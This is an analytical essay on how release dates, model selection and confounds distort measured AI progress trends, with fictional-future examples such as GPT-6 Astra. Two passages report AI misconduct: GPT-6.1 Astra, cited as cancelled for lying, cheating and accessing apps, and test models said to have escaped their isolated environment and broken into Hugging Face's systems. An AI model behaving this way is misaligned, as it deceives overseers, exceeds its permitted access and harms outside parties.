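Astra was released in stages. On 3 September, OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations and said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that ChatGPT subscribers and developers would get it "over the coming days". The first customers were companies on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, and Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes the frustration of subscribers who had to wait. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business and Pro customers began to get the model a day later. By the morning of 5 September in China, Altman had opened it to every paid plan from Plus upwards, according to IT之家's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026). OpenAI's changelog dates the API release to 3 September, although the launch post from the same day said API access was still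 a few days away.

Two days make no meaningful difference to a capability trend. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points per year, they amount to less than a tenth of a point.

The restrictions on the released model matter more. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test without the safeguards that customers get. The released version refuses to write such attacks, though OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for approved defenders over the following weeks. A chart that enters 100% under the release date of 3 September therefore shows what the model could do by then without safeguards, not what customers could do with it.

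General indices can also rank a model before it is generally available. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access. That date is right for a chart of the best model in existence, but too early for a chart of models anyone could buy.

### A flagship that never came out

GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

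OpenAI withheld the GPT-6.1 flagship but released the cheaper tiers, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra performance", where Astra is the older GPT-6 flagship. An analyst who compared the best public model of each round would therefore find GPT-6.1 about level with GPT-6, or slightly behind, because the GPT-6.1 flagship is missing from the comparison.

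Delaying a model's release moves its point to the right on a chart, while cancelling the release removes the point. Companies are most likely to cancel a model whose abilities worry them. If they withhold strong models more often, public scores will increasingly understate what they can build. Companies can also use a withheld model to train ones they release, as Meta did when it distilled Llama 4 Behemoth into Maverick.

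### How one table dates its models

Even someone compiling a careful table has to choose among these dates. Epoch AI's table lists "GPT-3.5 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 6 November 2023 but "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 25 January 2024, 80 days later and the same day as "GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)". The second date may be a mistake, or it may follow a rule about previews that the table does not explain. The gap does not affect Epoch AI's frontier trend, because GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly below the original GPT-4 and so never held the record.

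GPT-5 Pro held the record, with a score of 150.3. Epoch AI dates the model to 7 October 2025, about when developers got it through the API, but ChatGPT's Pro subscribers had been using it since GPT-5's launch on 7 August. The model is about 2.1 points below Epoch AI's trend line on the October date, but would be almost exactly on the line if dated to August. A reader could therefore mistake the delay between the ChatGPT and API releases for slowing progress.

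Previews cause a different problem when the developer keeps training the model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and o1 on 17 December. Epoch AI gives them separate rows, with scores of 135.8 and 142.7. Merging the two under the earlier date would make a gain of nearly seven points appear three months too early.

A model's reported score can change after its release date. OpenAI's system card for Astra says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A chart that combines GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the card with its July launch date may therefore pair a newer version with an older date. OpenAI also revised Astra's own results on HealthBench, a medical test, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original runs.

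### What errors in dates do to a slope

How much such errors matter depends on whether they are constant, drift over time or vary at random. Suppose that scores rise by β points per month when an analyst dates each model by the month t in which the developer finished it. The release comes later, after a lag that can be written as

lag = a + b × t + u

Here a is a fixed delay, b is the amount by which the delay grows each month, and u is a random part that averages zero and has nothing to do with t. If the analyst fits a line to scores against release dates, the expected slope is

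β × (1 + b) × var(t) / ((1 + b)² × var(t) + var(u))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fixed delay a does not appear. If every developer waited seven months, the whole line would move seven months to the right and keep its slope.

If the delay grows or shrinks steadily and has no random part, the formula reduces to β / (1 + b). A delay that lengthens by one month per year makes progress look slower than it is, because each model is released a little longer after its completion than the one before it.

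A random delay also flattens the line. When b is zero, the formula becomes β × var(t) / (var(t) + var(u)). The models with the latest recorded dates include a disproportionate number that came out unusually late. These models are older than their dates suggest and have lower scores, so they pull down the right-hand end of the line. Models that came out unusually quickly are overrepresented at the left-hand end, and they raise it.

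For dates spread evenly over 24 months, var(t) is 24² / 12 = 48. A random error with a standard deviation of 3 months has a variance of 9, so the factor is 48 / 57 = 0.84. The next table applies the formula to a true slope of 14 points per year.

| Lag between completion and release | Slope on release dates |
|---|---|
| Always seven months | 14.0 |
| Grows by one month per year | 12.9 |
| Shrinks by one month per year | 15.3 |
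| Random, 3-month standard deviation, 48 months of models | 13.4 |
| Random, 3-month standard deviation, 24 months of models | 11.8 |
| Random, 3-month standard deviation, 12 months of models | 8.0 |

Random errors do much more damage over a short period. Someone looking for a slowdown within the past year could underestimate the slope by over 40% because of uneven release schedules alone. The three-month figure is an assumption, because too few developers publish completion dates to measure the spread. The formula also assumes that the analyst uses every model, but a frontier trend uses only record-holders, and a wrong date can change which models those are.

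GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra were released about 42 months apart, but their data cutoffs are 55 months apart, because the wait from cutoff to release shrank from more than 17 months to about four. Any gain between the two models is therefore about a quarter slower per year when measured by cutoff dates instead of release dates. I would not read much into the lower rate, since a developer can add recent text late in training, but the difference shows that the choice of date can change a growth rate substantially.

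In a comparison of two models, misdating one by four months when progress is 14 points per year creates an error of about 4.7 points, roughly what OpenAI's flagship gained from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. The error grows with the pace of progress. A seven-month lag like GPT-4's creates an error of 3.5 points at the 6 points per year that Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, and 8.2 points at the current rate of 14.

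### An accurate date can still mislead

Even when release dates are accurate, an effect attributed to them may come from something else that changed in the same period. The clearest example is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which examined whether newer models make better use of their training compute, using 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

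They divided the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The constant r is the score from guessing, c is the level of log compute at which models start to beat guessing, α is the gain from further compute, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

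That advantage was large, at 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. An analyst could easily have attributed it to better architectures or better methods in general.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected a narrower cause, which they call training on the test task. This means training a model on the kind of work a test involves. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. In late 2023, developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Some mixed question-and-answer examples into pretraining, and others chose the training data mixture that gave the best benchmark scores.

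To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little.

| Average difference in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
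| Newer against older models, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The remaining half a point was not statistically significant. For the third row, the researchers used only older models and gave some copies the practice, which recreated a gap slightly larger than the one between the two periods. This check is the strongest part of the study because the researchers caused the gap themselves instead of inferring its cause.

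The researchers also changed the form of the questions. A tester can list four answers and ask for a letter, or can measure which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the continuation method, newer and older models differed by about a point at most. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. They made the opposite change to MMLU, and the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. The lead should have remained if newer models had memorised the MMLU questions or simply knew more facts, so much of it was skill at multiple choice.

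In this case, the release date was a proxy for the amount of practice. Differences in practice may also account for some of the variation that Mertens and colleagues could not attribute to compute, period or developer in their MMLU-Pro data. Among the older models in the practice experiment, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores at the start and 95% after 64,000 practice examples.

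Newer models still made some progress. The adjustment removes a real improvement on GSM8K, because the mathematics practice consisted of worked problems and users want models that can solve such problems. On MMLU it removes more of an artefact, because skill at choosing between A, B, C and D is worth much less to users. Comparing models at equal training compute also hides reductions in running costs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but costs far more to run. They also found some progress at equal compute. After equal practice, models since November 2023 still improved on the best accuracy available at each level of compute, but only by about a sixth as much as before the adjustment.

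### Whether the finding holds for current models

The study covers models that are small by today's standards, and it stops in 2024. Its results held for another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and the researchers found the same problem on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not offer the fine-tuning needed to give the model extra practice and has not published the training compute needed to match it with an older model.

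Practice probably still matters, because much of the training that developers now do after pretraining is on mathematics, programming and computer use, the main subjects of current benchmarks. In its launch post, OpenAI attributes Astra's professional skills partly to targeted training for professional settings. An older model with the same training would presumably close some of the gap.

Practice with a test format cannot explain all the recent gains. Earlier vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench using flaws from June to August 2026, after the model's data cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Astra could not have memorised these answers, though it may have practised writing exploits in general. Its contribution to new results on the gaps between prime numbers is stronger evidence, because no practice set contains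 the answer to an open problem.

The size of the effect in current models is therefore unknown. A positive date coefficient at equal compute still needs the same caution, because it includes the effect of everything developers started doing in that period, including training models more for the tests.

### When the release date is the right one

Anyone can look up a model's release date, usually to the day, and it refers to roughly the same event at every company. The end of training would be a better date for measuring a laboratory's progress, but outsiders seldom know it. Data cutoffs are easier to find and help in choosing test questions that a model cannot have seen, but they are a poor guide to when a developer finished its work.

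For some questions, the release date is also the right variable rather than a proxy. A school that wants to know when its pupils could first use a model of GPT-4's ability needs the March 2023 release date, and the seven months of work before it are irrelevant. The same is true for an economist studying AI's effect on freelance work, or a bank that wants to know when ordinary criminals gained a new tool. For them, the lag between development and release is not an error, and a cancelled model doesn't belong in the data because nobody could use it.

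Studies that measure a model's effects from its release date need to specify whose access they mean. Astra reached selected organisations on 3 September, but OpenAI left it off by default for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. A survey of office workers might therefore find no effect until well after the official date.

Release dates are least useful for judging risks inside the companies. In July 2026, two months before Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now requires safeguards for Astra from the start of internal use. To find out when a dangerous ability first existed, an evaluator needs the date internal use began, which OpenAI has not published.

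## Trend lines: how the choice of models changes the slope

A trend line reduces many models to one number, the slope, usually given in points per year. Even with four models, the slope depends heavily on which ones the line connects. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini share a release date in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini came out twelve days apart in March 2026. The same four scores that split differently into generation and tier also give four different slopes, depending on which 2025 model is connected to which 2026 model.

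| From | To | Change in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | +6.49 | +11.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 Mini | +3.42 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.67 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 | +10.58 | +18.4 |

The first two lines each stay within one tier, and one is twice as steep as the other. The remaining two connect models from different tiers. One slopes slightly downward, making OpenAI's models appear to be getting worse, and the other is steeper than the trend for the whole frontier. A least-squares line through all four models rises by 8.0 points per year.

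### When the mix of models changes

A chart with hundreds of models has the same problem if the share of small models changes over time. Suppose flagships score F on average, small models score G points less, and small models make up a share s of all releases. The average score is then

average = F − s × G

If flagships score 7 points higher than small models on average, and small models go from 20% to 50% of releases, the overall average falls by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, although no model got worse. If both groups improved by 2 points, the overall average would still fall by 0.1 points, an example of Simpson's paradox.

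In Epoch AI's table, every Gemini model from March to August 2026 is a Flash or Flash-Lite. A line from Gemini 3.1 Pro (February, score 154.6) to Gemini 3.6 Flash (July, 154.1) falls by 1.1 points per year, but a line from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash rises by 4.1 points per year.

One model can distort a longer series. Epoch AI's table has 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

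| OpenAI models in the line | Points per year |
|---|---|
| All 15 | 10.7 |
| All except GPT-5.5 Instant | 15.3 |
| Only the six that set a new OpenAI record | 16.9 |

GPT-5.5 Instant affects the slope so much because it is the last model in the series and is far below the others released around the same time. Points near the ends have the most effect on the slope of a least-squares line, so a fast model released last lowers the slope much more than it would in the middle of the series.

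*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests models of all sizes on questions from professional cybersecurity exams and plots their scores against release date. Scores rise overall, but the pace varies with model size. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters improved so much that Qwen3 14B came close to Llama 3.1 405B. At the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the highest average for almost a year, until Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. The same chart can therefore show rapid progress or almost none, depending on which model sizes are compared.

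Keppler and colleagues credit the small models' gains to better training, particularly better data, but the chart can't rule out distillation or longer training. They also report that Llama 4 did not improve on Llama 3, but the released Llama 4 models use far fewer parameters per token than the largest Llama 3.1 model. Gemma 3 scored lower than Gemma 2, which is harder to explain away.

### How Epoch AI chooses its models

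Epoch AI lists dated versions of a model separately but merges each version's effort settings, keeping the highest score on each benchmark. A model's index score can therefore reflect a combination of results that no single setting achieves. Newer models also tend to have more settings, which gives them more chances of a lucky high score and probably makes the trend slightly too steep.

For the frontier trend, Epoch AI divides models into reasoning and non-reasoning models and keeps only those that had the highest score in their group at release. The line through the 13 reasoning models rises by 14 points per year, and the line through the ten earlier, non-reasoning models rises by 6. (The division is crude. Everything after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model, including GPT-4.1, which isn't one, but GPT-4.1 never set a record.)

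This rule doesn't exclude small or fast models. The first reasoning model on the frontier is o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview and which scored 0.9 points higher. Two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024 and February 2025, are on the non-reasoning frontier. Both scored lower than the earlier o1-mini, so they are included only because Epoch AI separates reasoning models from non-reasoning ones.

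Removing the distilled and speed-optimised models changes the slopes little. With o1-preview in place of o1-mini, the reasoning trend rises from 14.2 to 14.4 points per year. Without the Flash models, Gemini 2.0 Pro joins the non-reasoning frontier and the slope falls from 6.4 to 6.2. Removing OpenAI's five costly Pro settings has a larger effect. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 replace their Pro versions, and the reasoning trend falls to 13.2. A frontier trend is still much steadier than a line through every release, because the frontier excludes weak models.

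A firm that plans around small models and assumes progress of 14 points per year would have expected too much. OpenAI's five mini reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Mini, improved by 8.0 points per year. If GPT-5.6 Terra counts as the next in that line, the figure rises to 10.3.

A frontier trend can also miss a pause in improvement, because it is fitted only to record-setting models. The last record in the data is Claude Fable 5's, from 9 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July but scored about a point lower, so the fit excludes them and ends in June. By the end of August the extended line had reached 165, while the record was still 162.5. The record is within Epoch AI's prediction interval, so the gap is not evidence of a slowdown. But even a long run of models scoring just below the record would leave the fitted slope unchanged until a new model beat it.

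### Where one trend ends and the next begins

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, combined reasoning models and all others in a single running record, which started in December 2021 and had 17 record-holders. The best-fitting date for a change in their slope was 8 April 2024, with 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

Both analyses find that the pace of progress roughly doubled, which makes the result more credible. They give less support to any one explanation for the change. In the earlier analysis, the 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The later analysis could not have found a different date, because it divides the models by type in advance.

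Ho and colleagues also found that the slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of their threshold of a twofold increase. When they tested the method on artificial data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale. If a one-point gain represents a smaller advance near 160 than near 130, the number of points gained per year could double while progress stayed steady. Choosing different models cannot settle this, because it doesn't change what a point on the scale means.

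### METR's time-horizon trend

METR's trend plots each model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete about half the time) instead of its ECI score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the trend using 13 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left some out because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. Others were no longer available or needed too many changes to the testing software. METR classes 11 of the 14 as state of the art.

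A model must therefore be near the frontier, and METR must also have chosen to test it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR prioritises evaluations used to assess risks from autonomous AI and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, although the Pro version of GPT-5.5 had set Epoch AI's record in April.

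METR's older results cover more models, so they show what happens under other rules for choosing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes in September. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 86 minutes in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes in November. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between them divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons.

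| From | To | Days between releases | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 217 | 193 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 186 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 258 |

Progress looks almost twice as fast across Anthropic's Opus models as across its Sonnet models. A trend line from Opus to Sonnet is even less steep than the Sonnet line. All three rates are rough, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from under two hours to 21 hours.

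The choice of starting year has an even larger effect. With the new tasks, METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 (using older results for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, horizons grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold per year. If progress did speed up, the shortest period best describes the current pace, but its estimate uses the fewest models.

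ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another source of error, the estimates of how long each task takes a person. Including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

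Corrections that affect new models more than old ones change the slope. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction at the end of a two-year line would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 139. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models' positions on the chart are the least certain. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

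### Regression with tier and vendor effects

Instead of discarding models below the frontier, an analyst can keep them all and allow for their differences in a regression:

C_m = μ + β × t_m + tier effect + vendor effect + ε_m

C_m is the score of model m, t_m is its release date, and β is the slope. The constant μ sets the starting level, and ε_m is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The tier effect adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for all models in each tier, such as mini or nano. The vendor effect does the same for each developer.

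The 15 OpenAI models share a vendor, so only tier and date matter. The slope is 12.1 points per year with separate effects for Pro, main, mini, nano and Instant models, counting GPT-5.3 Codex as a main model. GPT-5.5 Instant no longer influences the slope because it is the only model in its tier, so its tier effect matches its score exactly.

The combined slope of 12.1 points per year is an improvement on 10.7, but the regression assumes that every tier progresses at the same speed. Separate lines give 20.2 points per year for the Pro models, 13.6 for the main models, 8.5 for nano and 5.6 for mini. (The Pro figure drops to 15.7 if GPT-5 Pro is dated to August, when ChatGPT subscribers got it.) The mini and nano models are only four of the 15, but they have 43% of the weight in the combined slope because seven months separate the two models in each tier. The combined slope is therefore an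 average that describes no tier particularly well. An analyst can let the slope vary by tier, but the mini and nano slopes would then each be based on only two models.

Vendor effects deal with a similar problem. If a developer whose models score 10 points below the leaders starts releasing a new model every month, the overall average falls. With a vendor effect, the regression compares that developer's models only with its own earlier models. Developers with a single release date, such as Thinking Machines with its two Inkling models, then contribute nothing to the slope.

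These adjustments work only if release date and model tier sometimes vary separately. If the only models available were GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the newer model would also be the smaller one. A gain of 5 points from the date and a loss of 5.67 from the tier would fit the scores exactly as well as no gain and a loss of 0.67, so no statistical method could separate the two effects. For Google's models after February 2026, a regression would have to estimate the missing Pro scores from the earlier gap between Pro and Flash, which has not been stable.

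The effects of training compute and training methods are even harder to separate, because developers have increased compute and improved methods at the same time. Suppose scores rise by 14 points per year while compute grows at a constant rate. Compute could account for 10 of those points and better methods for 4, or the other way round, and the scores would be the same.

In practice, date and the logarithm of compute are not perfectly correlated, so a regression can estimate the effect of each, but imprecisely. If their correlation is r, the standard error of each effect is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. That factor is 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 7.1 at r = 0.99. Adding models that follow the same pattern reduces the standard errors only slowly. A single large model trained with old methods, or a small one trained with new methods, could reduce them more than dozens of ordinary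 releases would.

### Estimating progress in training methods

Ho and colleagues looked for models in which compute varies and methods do not. They used families such as Llama 3.1, whose members differ in size but share the same data and training method. Their equation is

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability on the original scale of the index, F is the compute of its final training run, and k is the gain in capability from more compute. The remainder, b, represents the quality of the methods.

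Estimating k within each family and averaging the results for three Llama families gave a value of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b can be calculated for every model whose training compute is known. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 per year. A developer therefore needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later, a reduction by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168).

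The central estimate of sixfold progress per year is very uncertain, mainly because estimates of k vary between model families. The first two Llama families give values of 0.18 and 0.20, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and methods explain more. Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold progress per year, and the intervals for the three families together range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

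Other reasonable choices lead to quite different answers.

| Method | Yearly reduction in training compute |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, without distilled models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Distilled models included | about 5-fold |
| Models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| k estimated from all models together | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
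| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | about 10-fold (2 to 400) |

The fourth estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. The regression in the fifth row has correlated causes, and Ho and colleagues use it only as a check.

Direct comparisons between two models are even more erratic. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that treating this as a monthly rate would imply 5¹²-fold progress per year, or about 240 million-fold. The gap in compute arose because the two developers made different choices at about the same time.

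### Should distilled models count?

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because F covers only the final training run, not the teacher's compute. In the equation, if a student's full compute, including its share of the teacher's, is m times the recorded figure, its b is too high by k × ln m. With k at 0.168, leaving out half of the compute (m = 2) makes the student's methods look almost five months ahead of their time, and leaving out nine-tenths (m = 10) makes them look nearly 16 months ahead.

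This affects the slope only if distillation becomes more common over the period. If the share of frontier models that were distilled rose steadily from 0% to 100% over three years, with m = 2 for each distilled model, the estimate would rise from 5.9-fold to about 7.4-fold per year. That bias is small compared with the uncertainty about k.

When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back, the estimate fell slightly, to about fivefold, whereas one would expect it to rise if distilled models look unusually efficient. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distilled models, because including them also let the researchers add the Qwen 2.5 family, which changed k to 0.1625. The 95% interval for the yearly rise in b was 0.0 to 0.5, far too wide to detect a difference between fivefold and sixfold.

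Excluding all distilled models from a trend estimate can also leave out real progress, because better distillation methods, such as the one Alibaba used for Qwen3, are part of that progress.

Which distilled models an analyst can exclude also depends on what developers disclose. An analyst can remove the models that Google, Meta and DeepSeek have named as distilled, but might leave in GPT-5.4 mini, whose origin is unclear, so the resulting trend partly reflects which developers disclose less. Ho and colleagues suggest that even o3, a frontier model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They add that many recent models probably trained on text from other models, in unknown amounts, so no clear line separates distilled models from the rest.

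Excluding distilled models makes sense for estimating how much compute a developer would need to build a frontier model without a stronger teacher model to learn from. Someone who wants to know how cheaply a company can build a capable model once a teacher exists should include them. To measure the combined effort of a developer such as Google, it would be best to keep the distilled model and add its share of the teacher's compute, but developers rarely publish those figures.

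### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Cheap models are a nuisance in most trends, but they are the main evidence for one question: how fast does the cost of a given capability fall? For a score S and a date t, the quantity to track is

cost(S, t) = the lowest cost among all models released by t that score at least S

A small model that scores far below the record can still lower the cost of reaching a given score. For example, the July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 154.4 on the ECI, while the much larger V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April. Neither model appears on a frontier chart, but the new Flash model could easily set a record on a chart of the cost of reaching 149 points.

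Adding a hundred weak or expensive models to the sample does not change the lowest cost of reaching the required score, and nobody needs to decide which tier a model belongs to. Missing data can still distort this measure. Testers who concentrate on flagships may not find out for months that a small model has reached the required score, and costs will then appear to fall more slowly than they do.

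*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year, halving every 3.2 months. The cost can fall much faster in individual cases. The cost of scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a drop of 750-fold, or more than 80-fold per year.

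Epoch AI's 13-fold figure concerns the cost of using a model, whereas Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure concerns the compute needed to train one. Cheaper chips, lower profit margins, quantisation and shorter reasoning can all reduce the cost of use without any improvement in training. Distillation reduces it too, and readers cannot tell from the price of the student's answers what the developer spent on the teacher. A model may also reach the required score because its developer trained it for that kind of test, in which case the score has become cheaper to reach but the broader ability may not have.

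In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 15% of the cost per task. A line of flagship scores would show no gain between these two models, even though a buyer would get the same measured performance for much less money. Annualised, a cost drop of this size in under three months would be more than a thousandfold. That rate is no more meaningful than the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4, because Astra and Sol belong to different tiers.
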